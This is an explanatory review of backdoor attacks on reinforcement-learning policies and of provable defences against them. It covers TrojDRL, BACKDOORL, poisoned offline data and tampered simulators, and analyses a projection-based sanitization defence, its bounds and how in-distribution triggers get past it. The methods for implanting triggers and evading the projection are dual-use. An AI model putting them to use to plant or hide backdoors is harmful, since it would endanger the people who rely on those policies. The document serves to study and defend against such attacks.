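# Provable defences against backdoored reinforcement-learning policies, and the limits of their guarantees

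## How a policy gets a backdoor, and what a guarantee against it states

Reinforcement learning trains software to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. At each step the *agent*, the program that makes the decisions, receives a description of its *environment*, which is everything outside the agent. It then chooses an *action* and receives a number called the *reward*. The *state*, which is the environment's condition at a given moment, changes partly because of the action, and the next step begins. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, so the rule is encoded in a long list of numerical weights that nobody can read the way they would read a program.

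Training aims at a high *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode such as one game or one drive. Later rewards usually count for less: with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value. The *value* of a policy is its expected return:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 that maximum is 100, and roughly the next hundred steps matter. 1/(1−γ) appears repeatedly in theorems about defences, often squared, because one bad action can lower every reward after it.

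### The true state and the observation

An agent usually acts on observations, such as camera frames, lidar scans or GPS coordinates, rather than on the state itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. If the reading is wrong, the policy picks a turn that suits the reported position rather than the true one, and the car drives into a wall. When the true state is s, the agent receives ν(s) and draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), but the environment computes the reward and the next state from s and that action. The attacker changes only the observation, so it can cause harm only by changing the agent's action.

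How much of the observation an attacker can alter depends on the machine. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) deals with attackers who can manipulate only some of a robot's inputs, and includes experiments on a small wheeled robot called TurtleBot3.

A *backdoored policy* performs well on ordinary observations but misbehaves when a *trigger* is present, which can be a change to the observations or a sequence of events. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines this formally. The attacker starts from an optimal policy and can change it only on states that it does not reach in the *clean environment*, which has no trigger. Any change is allowed on those states, up to a limit on how abruptly the actions can vary. The trigger adds a perturbation to the current observation, which can depend on the whole episode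 so far. Under this definition, no number of clean test runs can expose the backdoor, because the policy acts exactly like the optimal one in all of them.

Backdoors first came up in image classifiers, where a trigger changes one label and has no further effect. In a policy, the damage can come later. Bharti and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent stands at a fork. Going left gives no immediate reward but a long-run return of γ/(1−γ), while going right gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.99, left is worth 99 and right is worth 1. An attacker who makes the agent go right by altering only the first observation therefore cuts its return from 99 to 1. Anyone monitoring the immediate rewards would rate the triggered step as the better one.

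A defender can also check a classifier's output against the correct label for an image, whereas many individual actions in a game or in driving are neither right nor wrong. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives this as one reason why malicious changes to a policy are hard to detect.

### TrojDRL and BackdooRL

In *TrojDRL*, an early backdoor attack, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) trained policies for six Atari games while placing a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of a small share of the frames and altering the corresponding rewards. When the attack targeted one particular action, altering 20,000 of 80 million states (0.025%) could be enough to implant the backdoor. With the patch on screen, those policies took the attacker's action 99 to 100% of the time.

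In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the attacked policies lost a life after 20 to 26 patched states on average, which is about the time between two hits of the ball. A normally trained policy lasted 723 states with the same patch. Without the patch, the attacked policies lasted 621 to 741 states and the normal one 613, with very wide spreads, so a buyer comparing them on clean games would have found no reason to prefer the normal one. Kiourti and colleagues' definition also requires that the patch not disrupt a normally trained policy, because a pattern that disrupts that policy too is a sign of ordinary fragility.

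TrojDRL needs an attacker who can alter the agent's input. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) removed that requirement in *BACKDOORL* by using the opponent's behaviour as the trigger. They trained simulated bodies for two-player contests, including sumo and a race to a finish line, in which the opponent triggers the backdoor by standing still for a while. The trigger reduced the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. In the race between humanoid figures, the rate fell from 47.1% to 9.9%, and most of the games ended in ties. The opponent's behaviour changes the true state, which the victim observes correctly. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker on a real road can drive a car into another car's camera view but cannot make a landmark disappear.

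*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) still divides backdoor attacks on policies into those triggered by perturbed observations and those triggered by another agent's sequence of actions. The distinction matters for defence because a filter can remove a foreign patch from an image, but it has nothing false to remove from an accurate image of an opponent standing still. Changes to the observation can be nearly as hard to notice. Vyas and colleagues define an *in-distribution trigger* as a combination of elements that look normal in the environment but almost never occur together naturally, such as an unexpected arrangement of traffic lights and road markings.

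### Three routes in

What a defender can use depends on where the attacker plants the backdoor. In the simplest case, a user who cannot afford the training downloads a finished policy or pays a firm to produce one, and the untrusted supplier can do anything during training. Wang and colleagues assume that such a user can spot suspicious program code but cannot find a backdoor in the weights. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis assume the user has the weights, the network's architecture and the original, unmodified environment, but finds retraining too expensive. The user can still run clean episodes. In Bharti and colleagues' example, someone who distrusts a driving policy test-drives the car for a few days in a closed facility.

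Someone other than the original trainer can insert a backdoor. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) did this by altering the weights of honestly trained policies after training, without using any training data. An attacker could upload the altered policy to a public repository under a name similar to the original's.

A user with some computing power might try fine-tuning the policy, which means training it a little more on clean episodes. Wang and colleagues tried this on their own victim policies with 1,000 normal episodes. The victims' win rate against an opponent using the trigger rose by 6.8 to 15.2 percentage points in three of the four contests and fell by 4.9 points in the fourth. Another 500 rounds of training changed it by about a point at most. They guess that normal episodes hardly ever contain the trigger, so the policy has no chance to unlearn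 its response.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. In *offline reinforcement learning*, a developer trains a policy from recorded trajectories, without further interaction with the environment. A *trajectory* is the record of one episode, and each step in it is a *transition*, made up of a state, action, reward and next state. Developers often get these records from others, who can alter them before publishing. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) altered 10% of the data for three robot-control tasks and one driving task, with no access to the environment or the training process, and tested the attack on nine training algorithms. Performance without the trigger fell by 3.4% on average. A trigger lasting 20 steps, about 5% of an episode, cut performance by 47.4% to 64.7%, depending on the task.

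The developer here can do much more than someone who has only a finished policy, because the developer has the records and controls the whole training process. The developer can split the data, discard parts of it, choose another algorithm or train a hundred times. But the developer may not know which records are false, and may also lack an environment for running clean episodes, since people often use recorded data because live interaction is slow or risky.

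The attacker may also tamper with the environment or the reward during live training. In one version of TrojDRL, the client runs the training and can watch it, while the attacker controls only the states and rewards that the environment returns. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers an even weaker attacker, a simulator developer who can neither see nor change the rewards because many users compute them in their own code. That developer can still plant a backdoor by changing how the simulator responds to actions. The backdoor carried over to a real robot, which normally crossed an intersection safely but accelerated and crashed into another vehicle when it saw the trigger.

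A defender facing this attack can inspect logs and retrain at will, but retraining in the same simulator risks reintroducing the same backdoor. Vyas, Caron and colleagues found a similar problem in the software library that stores an agent's experience during training. Every new policy trained with a compromised copy of that library inherits the backdoor, even if the user changes the architecture and starts from scratch.

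### Five questions for a certificate

A *certificate* is a proved statement that a named property holds against every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has yet invented. This improves on defences that block known attacks but fail against new ones. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), writing mostly about image classifiers, argue in *Position* that users will mistake such guarantees for general protection and may end up with "more security theater than actual security". Readers can avoid most of this overconfidence by checking five things about any certificate: which attacks it covers, within what budget, which property it protects, with what confidence, and compared with what baseline.

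A certified defence tends to cover a narrower range of attacks than the word "certified" suggests. A classifier's certificate against small changes in pixel values is unlikely to cover a rotated image, even if a person would hardly notice the rotation. Cullen and colleagues stress that an attacker needs only one attack that works, and can look for it outside the family of attacks in the theorem.

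Limits on how much an attacker can alter are comparable only when they use the same units. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), a certification method for offline training, counts whole trajectories. Adding or removing one uses 1 unit of the *poisoning budget* and replacing one uses 2, so a budget of 10 covers five replaced episodes, however much the attacker changes each one. TrojDRL's 0.025% stands for 20,000 altered states, spread at regular intervals through training. Under a count by trajectories, altering one state in an episode uses as much of the budget as altering a thousand, so an attack that alters a tiny fraction of states can still require an enormous budget if those states are spread across many episodes.

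The protected property is usually an action or a return. An *action certificate* guarantees that the policy's action at a given observation stays the same under poisoning within the budget. This is useful when, for example, the action is braking for a pedestrian. A *reward certificate* is a guaranteed lower bound on the return. An action certificate is weak on its own because the action it protects may be a bad one. Cullen and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, so it earns a certificate everywhere despite its low accuracy. Similarly, a driving policy that always brakes would have an action certificate at every observation but would never drive anywhere.

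Some certificates hold with certainty, and others hold with a stated probability. In the second kind, the randomness normally comes from the defender's own procedure, such as sampling clean episodes or adding noise to the inputs. An unlucky draw can void the guarantee, however unskilled the attacker is.

The baseline decides whether a bound has any content. Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker who perturbs observations within a permitted set can lower the value of a policy by at most

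2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R_max · D

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute terms and D measures how far a permitted perturbation can shift the policy's action probabilities, from 0 (no shift) to 1 (no overlap). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802. But the value of such a policy cannot exceed 100, so it cannot fall by more than 100 either. The theorem therefore has content only when D is below about 0.5%. A backdoored policy that switches to a different action at the trigger has D near 1 if the trigger lies in the permitted set, and for that policy the bound is *vacuous*: true, and no stronger than what holds for any policy. Zhang and colleagues used the theorem mainly as a reason to train policies whose actions change little under perturbation, and it serves well for that.

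### Restricting the trigger or restricting the data

The two main kinds of guarantee against backdoors limit the attacker at different stages. Bharti and colleagues let the attacker do almost anything to the policy before deployment but restrict the trigger at deployment. Their defence filters each observation before the policy receives it. Wu and colleagues limit how many training trajectories the attacker can change, and get their guarantee by having separately trained policies vote. The two guarantees have little in common when compared on the five questions.

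| | Bharti and colleagues: restricted trigger | Wu and colleagues: restricted data |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered | Triggers confined to directions in which clean observations vary least | Any addition, removal or replacement of training trajectories |
| Budget | A cap on the average size of the observations after triggering; the trigger may appear at every step | A cap on the number of changed trajectories |
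| Property | The policy's value with the trigger present | The action at one observation, or the return, in a clean environment |
| Confidence | Probability of at least 1−δ, where δ is a failure rate that the defender chooses | No failure probability in the definition |
| Baseline | The optimal policy in the clean environment | For actions, the policy trained on unaltered data; for the return, a fixed lower bound |

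Only a guarantee that restricts the trigger can help the user of a downloaded policy, who has no training data to examine and cannot redo the training. Such a guarantee rests on an assumption about the trigger's form, which the attacker chooses. A developer with a recorded dataset needs no assumption about the trigger but must assume that the attacker changed no more trajectories than the budget allows. Even then, the guarantee of Wu and colleagues applies to a clean test environment, not to one containing the trigger, where a backdoor does its harm.

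Guarantees that assume a budget of altered trajectories and defences that filter observations are both poorly suited to a tampered simulator. The simulator generates every training episode, so its developer can alter more trajectories than a budget is likely to cover. A user who has no other environment to test in also cannot collect the clean observations a filter would need to learn what is normal.

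## Removing triggers by projecting observations onto a safe subspace

A user who cannot retrain a downloaded policy can still control its inputs, and Bharti and colleagues base their defence on this. Clean observations fill only a small part of the space of possible observations, since most arrangements of pixels never appear in a given game. The user first measures which directions in that space clean play uses, then removes all other components from each observation before passing it to the policy. This eliminates any trigger that lies entirely in the unused directions. The policy's weights stay the same, and the user does not need to know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one.

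### The algorithm

Write each observation as a list of D numbers, which makes it a point s in a D-dimensional space. In Bharti and colleagues' version of Breakout, an observation consists of four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, so D = 28,224. Sanitization then takes four steps:

1. Run the untrusted policy π† for n episodes in the clean environment and take one observation from each, which gives independent samples s₁, …, sₙ.
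2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ̂ = (1/n)(s₁s₁ᵀ + … + sₙsₙᵀ), which records how the D numbers vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors û₁, …, û_D of Σ̂. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λ̂ᵢ is the variance of the clean samples along ûᵢ. Keep the d directions with the largest eigenvalues. They span the estimated safe subspace.
4. During deployment, replace every observation s by its projection P̂s, where P̂ = û₁û₁ᵀ + … + û_dû_dᵀ, and let π† choose an action from P̂s.

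Steps 2 and 3 are principal component analysis. The number d sets how much of each observation the projection keeps. At d = D the projection leaves every observation unchanged and so provides no defence, while at d = 0 the policy receives the same blank observation at every step.

The formulas assume that clean observations average zero; if they don't, the user subtracts the average first. The theorem applies exactly only if each sample also comes from step t of its episode with probability (1−γ)γ^t, the weighting that discounting gives to rewards.

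Finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of D³ operations but is done only once, while each projection takes on the order of D². For Breakout, that means about 22 trillion operations beforehand and 800 million at every step of play.

### What the theorem assumes

Under Bharti and colleagues' definition of a backdoored policy, π† matches an optimal policy π* in clean play. The definition's limit on how abruptly the actions can vary is, in symbols,

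‖π†(s) − π†(s′)‖₁ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖₂ for all s and s′

Here π†(s) is the list of action probabilities at s. The left side sums the absolute differences between two such lists, and the right side is L times the straight-line distance between the observations. A policy with this property is *L-Lipschitz*. Bharti and colleagues consider this reasonable because most policies are neural networks trained by gradient descent. But L can be very large for such a network, and a policy that always takes its highest-scoring action has no finite L, because its action can switch between neighbouring observations, however close they are.

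The requirement that π† be exactly optimal is less of a problem. No trained network meets it, but if π† falls short of the optimum by some amount in the clean environment, the same proof works with that amount added to the bound.

Now let Σ be the true covariance of clean observations, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_D, and let P be the projection onto its top d eigenvectors. Clean observations must stay within some fixed distance C₀ of the true safe subspace, so ‖s − Ps‖₂ ≤ C₀ with probability 1. (C₀ does not appear in the final bound.) They must also be *sub-Gaussian*, which means that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. In symbols,

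‖⟨s,v⟩‖_ψ₂ ≤ K · ‖⟨s,v⟩‖_L₂ for every direction v

where the left side measures how heavy the tails are along v and the right side contains the root-mean-square size along v. K is never below 1, and it grows quickly when a legitimate feature is rare. A pixel that lights up in one clean frame out of 10,000 and is otherwise zero forces K to be at least about 33.

The strongest assumption concerns the trigger. The perturbation f_t that the attacker adds to the observation at step t must lie entirely in the discarded directions:

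P f_t = 0

Finally, triggered observations must satisfy E‖s_t + f_t‖₂ ≤ B at every step. This bounds their average size, so an occasional trigger can still be very large.

The fork example, where left is worth 99 and right is worth 1, illustrates these conditions. States are points in a plane, and all states reachable in the clean environment lie on the horizontal axis. The fork is at F = (x, 0), where π† goes left. The attacker has made π† go right at B = (x, h), which clean play never visits. The action probabilities at F and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose absolute differences sum to 2, so the Lipschitz condition requires L·h ≥ 2. With L = 1, B must be at least 2 units above the axis.

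The adversary attacks by adding (0, h) to the observation at the fork. The agent then receives B and goes right. If the defender projects the observation onto the horizontal axis, (x, h) becomes (x, 0) again and the policy goes left.

### The guarantee

Two properties of the covariance matter for the theorem. The *discarded variance*, Λ = λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D, is the variance of clean observations in the directions the projection removes. The *eigengap*, g = λ_d − λ_{d+1}, is the difference between the smallest variance kept and the largest variance discarded, and it must be positive. Choose an error ε > 0 and a failure probability δ > 0. If the number of clean samples satisfies

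n ≥ [C · d · B² · L² · K⁴ · ‖Σ‖² / (g² · (1−γ)⁴ · ε²)] · (D + log(2/δ))

then, with probability at least 1−δ,

V* − V_sanitized ≤ [L/(1−γ)²] · √Λ + ε

V* is the value of the optimal policy in the clean environment, and V_sanitized is the value of the sanitized policy with the trigger active. ‖Σ‖ is λ₁, the largest eigenvalue of Σ, and C is a fixed constant that Bharti and colleagues do not specify.

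The first term on the right is the *approximation term*. It comes from removing directions in which clean observations vary slightly, so more data does not reduce it. It vanishes if clean observations never vary in those directions. The second term, ε, is the *estimation term*, which comes from learning the safe subspace from a finite sample.

In the abstract, Bharti and colleagues give the number of clean interactions as O(D/((1−γ)⁴ε²)). This omits the factor d, the eigengap and everything else that depends on the policy or the observations. These might be treated as constants in a small, well-behaved problem, but in Breakout d is about 20,000, so multiplying by d alone raises 28,224 to more than 560 million.

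### Why it holds

Write V(π) for the value of a policy in the clean environment and V_f(π) for its value with the trigger active. Let π†P be the policy that applies the true projection before acting, and π†P̂ the one that applies the estimated projection. Since V* = V(π†), the gap splits into three parts:

V* − V_f(π†P̂) = [V(π†) − V(π†P)] + [V(π†P) − V_f(π†P)] + [V_f(π†P) − V_f(π†P̂)]

The middle bracket measures what the trigger does to a policy with a perfect projection, and it is exactly zero. Projection is linear, and the trigger has no component in the safe subspace, so

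P(s + f) = Ps + Pf = Ps

The policy therefore receives the same input with the trigger as without it, so it chooses its actions with the same probabilities and the episode unfolds in the same way. This argument does not use L, B or the number of samples. It holds for triggers of any size, with any dependence on history, and for any behaviour the attacker has hidden in the weights. If a user knew the true safe subspace and the attacker could not reach it, the trigger would have no effect.

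The other two brackets compare pairs of policies, and Bharti and colleagues bound both with the *performance-difference lemma*. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π′ from then on. The lemma states that

V(π) − V(π′) = [1/(1−γ)] · E[Σₐ (π(a|s) − π′(a|s)) · Q(s, a)]

where the expectation is over the states that π visits, with later visits discounted. The idea is to change from π′ to π one step at a time and add up the effect of each change. This reduces a difference between two whole episodes to differences between action probabilities at single states.

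For the first bracket, π is the original policy and π′ is the perfectly projected one. No Q can exceed 1/(1−γ), and the Lipschitz condition limits the change in action probabilities at s to L·‖s − Ps‖. The average of ‖s − Ps‖ over clean states is at most the square root of its average square, which is √Λ. Multiplying these together gives L·√Λ/(1−γ)². One factor of 1/(1−γ) reflects how many steps count, and the other is the most that a single changed action can cost. (A slightly more careful version, using the fact that probabilities sum to 1, would halve the result.)

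The guarantee needs the Lipschitz condition because projection can move a clean observation to a point that clean play never visits, where the attacker could have planted any behaviour. Without a limit on how fast the policy changes across observations, the projection itself might activate the backdoor.

The last bracket compares the true and estimated projections while the trigger is active. Because the actions now depend on the whole history through f, Bharti and colleagues prove a version of the lemma for policies with memory. At each step the two inputs differ by (P − P̂)(s + f), whose average size is at most ‖P − P̂‖·B, so the bracket is at most B·L·‖P − P̂‖/(1−γ)². The trigger's size matters because, if the estimated subspace tilts slightly towards the trigger, a fraction of the trigger gets through, and more gets through when the trigger is larger.

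The remaining task is to bound ‖P − P̂‖, and the *Davis-Kahan theorem* does this. It limits how far the top eigenvectors of a matrix can rotate when the matrix changes a little:

‖P − P̂‖ ≤ (2√(2d)/g) · ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖

A small eigengap makes the rotation hard to control, because a little sampling noise can swap the last direction kept and the first one discarded when their variances are nearly equal. For sub-Gaussian samples, a standard result bounds ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ by a constant times K²·‖Σ‖·√((D + log(2/δ))/n), with probability at least 1−δ, once n is well above D. Setting the whole expression equal to ε and solving for n squares every factor, so (1−γ)² becomes (1−γ)⁴, √d becomes d and g becomes g².

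### What the numbers allow

With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the approximation term is 10,000·√Λ, while no policy's value exceeds 100. The bound is therefore vacuous unless the discarded variance, Λ, is below 0.0001. To keep the approximation term to 10, a tenth of the maximum value, Λ must be no more than 0.000001.

These figures depend on units. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, √Λ grows by a factor of 255 and L shrinks by the same factor, so only their product matters. Bharti and colleagues do not report L, K or B for their Atari policies, so nobody can compute the bound for those policies from the published results. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theorem to a radio-network controller with γ = 0.99. With 80 of 160 directions kept, its reported discarded variance of 0.69 gives an approximation term of about 8,300·L. In tests, however, the defence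 recovered all the lost return with as few as eight clean samples.

The sample requirement is even more demanding. The table uses the dimensions of Bharti and colleagues' smaller test, D = 32 and d = 24, with δ = 0.05, and sets C, K, B·L and ‖Σ‖/g to 1. These values are generous, because K and ‖Σ‖/g are never below 1, and a trigger that reliably changes the policy's action needs B·L of about 2 or more.

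| γ | Largest possible value | Approximation term for L = 1 | Discarded variance needed for a non-vacuous bound | Clean samples needed for ε = 10% of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100·√Λ | below 0.01 | 8.6 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000·√Λ | below 0.0001 | 860 million |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000,000·√Λ | below 0.000001 | 86 billion |

The requirement grows a hundredfold from one row of the table to the next because ε grows along with the largest possible value. If ε were fixed, the factor (1−γ)⁻⁴ would multiply the requirement by 10,000 per row.

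A small eigengap can raise the sample requirement much further. If g is a thousandth of ‖Σ‖, the requirement grows by a factor of a million, and the 860 million samples at γ = 0.99 become 860 trillion. A small gap is also hard to avoid, because g is never larger than λ_d, the smallest variance kept. Reducing the approximation term means keeping directions in which clean observations hardly vary, which makes λ_d small. Keeping many directions also limits λ_d, because it cannot exceed the total variance divided by d. With d = 20,000, if the leading direction holds just 5% of the total variance, ‖Σ‖/g is at least 1,000.

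Rare features increase the requirement further through K⁴. The pixel that lights up in one frame out of 10,000 multiplies it by more than a million by itself.

On easy distributions, the defence needs far fewer samples than the theorem specifies, because the theorem gives a number that is sufficient for any distribution meeting its assumptions. In the toy example, every clean observation lies on the horizontal axis, so a single sample away from the origin identifies the safe subspace perfectly. With γ = 0.99, ε = 10, B·L = 2 and the other constants set to 1, the theorem gives about 23 million samples for this example.

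### The Atari tests

Bharti and colleagues tested the defence on two games, using backdoors they trained with TrojDRL's reward-poisoning method and a similar scheme. In Boxing-RAM, the agent receives eight bytes of the game's memory from each of the last four time steps, or 32 numbers in total. One of the bytes is always zero in normal play, and the trigger sets it to 255. The policy then walks up to its opponent and takes punches without fighting back. In Breakout, the trigger is a 6-by-6-pixel square in the top left of the arena, and the policy responds by not moving, so it quickly loses its lives.

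The experiments included four independent trials per setting, each estimating the return from five episodes. With enough samples, the sanitized policy recovered its clean performance in both games while the trigger was active. Sample sizes went up to 24 in Boxing-RAM and 36,864 in Breakout. Twenty episodes per setting are enough to show a collapse or a recovery, but not a small remaining loss.

With that much data, the theorem's guarantees would be vacuous in both games. With γ = 0.99 and the same generous constants as in the table, the estimation term is about 60,000 for the 24 samples in Boxing-RAM and about 1.2 million for the 36,864 samples in Breakout. The largest possible value is only 100. Bringing the estimation term down to 10 in Breakout would take about 560 trillion samples. The tests also fall outside the regime that the proof uses, in which n is well above D. Boxing-RAM has 24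 samples for 32 dimensions, and Breakout has only about 1.3 times as many samples as its 28,224 dimensions.

Nearly all of the gap between the theorem and the measurements probably comes from the estimation term rather than the approximation term. Bharti and colleagues kept every direction with an estimated eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰, so the directions they discarded had almost no variance in the samples. If the true variances were equally small and L were 1, the approximation term would be below 0.3 in Boxing-RAM and at most just over 9 in Breakout.

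Boxing-RAM shows why that term is so pessimistic. Every clean sample has a zero in the byte that the attacker uses, and so does every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue, because it is a combination of the samples. The projection therefore removes this trigger completely, even after a single sample. Further samples only help the projection preserve more of the real game, so that the policy can play properly. Once there are 24 linearly independent samples, they span the whole safe subspace and the estimation error is zero. This does not follow from the Davis-Kahan step, which relies on the error in the estimated variances. That error remains large after 24 samples even when the estimated subspace is exactly right.

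The experiments confirm that the algorithm works in the case that suits it best, where the trigger changes a part of the observation that stays constant in clean play. They are weaker evidence that it works when the trigger lies in directions where clean observations vary slightly. The theorem covers such triggers too, but a small error in the estimated subspace could let part of the trigger through. The experiments provide no evidence about triggers that break the subspace assumption, such as the in-distribution triggers of Vyas and colleagues.

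The amount of clean data also matters in practice. Each independent sample requires one clean episode. Bharti and colleagues found that about twice as many correlated samples worked as well as independent ones, which reduces the number of episodes. They used 32,768 samples to study the choice of d in Breakout. Collecting that many independent ones would take 32,768 episodes. If each episode were a one-hour test drive, that would be nearly four years of continuous driving, whereas in their motivating example a user tests the car for a few days.

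### Choosing how many directions to keep

The theorem takes d as known, but a real user has to estimate it. Bharti and colleagues varied d and found that performance fell when it was too small, because the projection removed information the policy needed to play, and when it was too large, because the projection kept directions that the trigger could use. They set d just before the first sharp drop in the eigenvalues, at 24 for Boxing-RAM and near 20,000 for Breakout.

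They looked for that drop on a logarithmic scale, but the theorem depends on the absolute gap. A fall from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² looks large on a logarithmic plot, yet the eigengap is only about 10⁻⁶. A user could follow their rule and get a good result even though the theorem would require quadrillions of samples.

It is also easier to notice that d is too small than that it is too large. A user can detect a d that is too small by running the sanitized policy in the clean environment and comparing its return with the original policy's. A d that is too large causes no loss in clean play, and the user has no trigger to test it with. This suggests choosing the smallest d that preserves clean performance, since each extra direction gives the attacker more ways to get a trigger through the projection.

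### Independent re-tests

Vyas and colleagues re-ran the Breakout defence with 32,768 samples and d = 20,000, and it again removed the simple corner square while preserving the agent's performance. The results of two later comparisons were more mixed. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested the defence on three Atari games as a baseline for its own, and *Plan2Cleanse* includes it in a comparison on two.

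| Test | Game | Clean, no defence | Clean, sanitized | Triggered, no defence | Triggered, sanitized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Breakout | 445.3 | 212.2 | 33.1 | 220.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | Space Invaders | 722.2 | 281.8 | 114.1 | 428.9 |
| Yu and colleagues | Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 901.5 | 141.2 | 825.1 |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | Breakout | 22.93 | 21.46 | 16.25 | 21.46 |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | Pong | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.033 | 0.973 |

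In Yu and colleagues' tests, sanitization helped a lot when the trigger was present but reduced the score by about half or more when it was absent. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to the projection, which alters every observation whether or not it contains a trigger.

Too little clean data may partly explain the losses in clean play. In their timing test, Yu and colleagues fitted the projection on 10 clean episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, or at most 20,000 highly correlated frames. A covariance matrix built from so few frames can miss directions that the policy needs, which has the same effect as choosing d too small. If they used the same fit for the scores, losses in clean play would be expected.

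But the *Plan2Cleanse* comparison used only 12,000 clean steps and found a loss of 6% in clean Breakout and 3% in clean Pong. Its Breakout agent scored about 23 points, while Yu and colleagues' scored 445. A weaker player clears fewer bricks and sees fewer board arrangements, so its clean observations may fit into a smaller subspace that takes less data to learn. Differences in scoring or image processing could also explain some of the contrast.

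The evidence on running time is clearer. Yu and colleagues found that 1,000 episodes took 13.75 minutes without a defence and 1.29 hours with the projection, which also needed 0.93 hours of preparation. Vyas and colleagues report that the algorithm ran for several days, longer than it had taken to train the agent. This is a problem for a defence intended for users who lack the resources to train a policy. Most of the computation is due to the size of D, so Boxing-RAM, with 32 numbers per observation, needs only about a thousand operations per projection.

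## Triggers that survive the projection

Any trigger f has two perpendicular parts: Pf, which lies in the safe subspace, and f − Pf, which lies in the discarded directions. Projecting a triggered observation gives

P(s + f) = Ps + Pf

so the projection removes f − Pf and passes Pf on to the policy unchanged. More clean data does not help, since a better estimate of the subspace only brings the result closer to this formula. If the whole trigger lies in the safe subspace, then Pf = f and the policy receives all of it.

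Such a trigger does not refute the theorem of Bharti and colleagues, because it violates the theorem's assumption that Pf = 0. But the attacker chooses the trigger and has no reason to satisfy that assumption, which Bharti and colleagues list as a limitation.

Relaxing the assumption to allow a small Pf helps very little. If the average size of Pf is at most b at every step, the argument that bounds the estimation error also shows that the bound grows by L·b/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99, this term is 10,000·L·b, while no policy's value exceeds 100, so the bound is informative only if L·b is below 0.01. A trigger that switches the policy from one action to another with certainty requires L·‖Pf‖ of at least 2. The relaxed theorem would therefore cover small leaks through the projection, but not a leak that reliably activates the backdoor.

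### Ordinary elements in an unusual combination

A trigger can lie in the safe subspace even if clean play never produces it. Suppose a driving policy observes a traffic signal as two numbers, one for the red lamp and one for the green, each 1 when its lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark. In clean driving, a third of the observations are (1, 0) for red, a third are (0, 1) for green, and a third are (0, 0) for neither. The two lamps are never lit together, so an attacker could use (1, 1) as a trigger.

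The three clean observations do not lie on one line, so they vary in both directions of the plane. The variance is 1/3 along the direction that contrasts red with green and 1/9 along the direction in which both lamps change together. A projection that keeps both directions leaves (1, 1) unchanged. Dropping the weaker direction turns (1, 1) into (1/3, 1/3), but it does the same to (0, 0), so the policy loses some information about normal traffic. The discarded variance of 1/9 would also make the approximation term about 3,300·L at γ = 0.99.

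The projection only removes directions, so it cannot exclude a new combination of the directions it keeps. Ashcraft and Karra (2021) had a name for such triggers before the defence existed. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, they call a trigger *in-distribution* if it is a pattern in observations that the environment can produce, and *simple* if it is not. One of their examples for Breakout is a particular combination of ball position, speed and direction.

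Ashcraft and Karra demonstrated a trigger made from ordinary parts of the environment in LavaWorld, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal by passing through a gap in a wall of lava. Each grid also contains a separate strip of three lava squares. When the strip and the wall form a cross or a T, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. It reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern and entered the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it. An attacker doesn't have to tamper with the agent's camera, because the lava is actually in the grid. Ashcraft and Karra suspected that such triggers would be harder to detect, since detection methods usually look for anomalies.

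### A missing tile in Breakout

Vyas and colleagues tested the projection against a trigger of this type in Breakout, where the ball knocks tiles out of a wall. Their trigger is a single missing tile that the game's mechanics would not normally allow. This might not count as in-distribution by Ashcraft and Karra's strict definition, since the game may never produce the frame. But the projection's effect depends on whether the tile's pixels vary in clean play. If two clean frames differ only in that tile, their difference is exactly the trigger, so the trigger lies in the span of clean observations.

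Vyas and colleagues implanted the backdoor with the TrojDRL method that Bharti and colleagues had used. With the tile missing, the sanitized agent scored no better than the unprotected one at any sample size they tried. They also fixed the sample size at 32,768 and varied the number of directions kept, up to 28,000 of the 28,224, which made little difference. Performance improved slightly beyond 25,000 directions. Better trigger removal cannot explain this, because with the same samples, a projection that keeps more directions keeps everything that a smaller one does, including the trigger. The improvement may have come from preserving more of the rest of the screen, or from chance.

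The projection itself is unlikely to have caused the failure by doing damage, because the same procedure restored the agent's play when the trigger was a white square in the corner. The sanitized images also still show the gap in the wall. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the guarantees may not hold against all realistic triggers "as claimed". This is a fair warning to users, although the original claim covered only triggers in the discarded directions.

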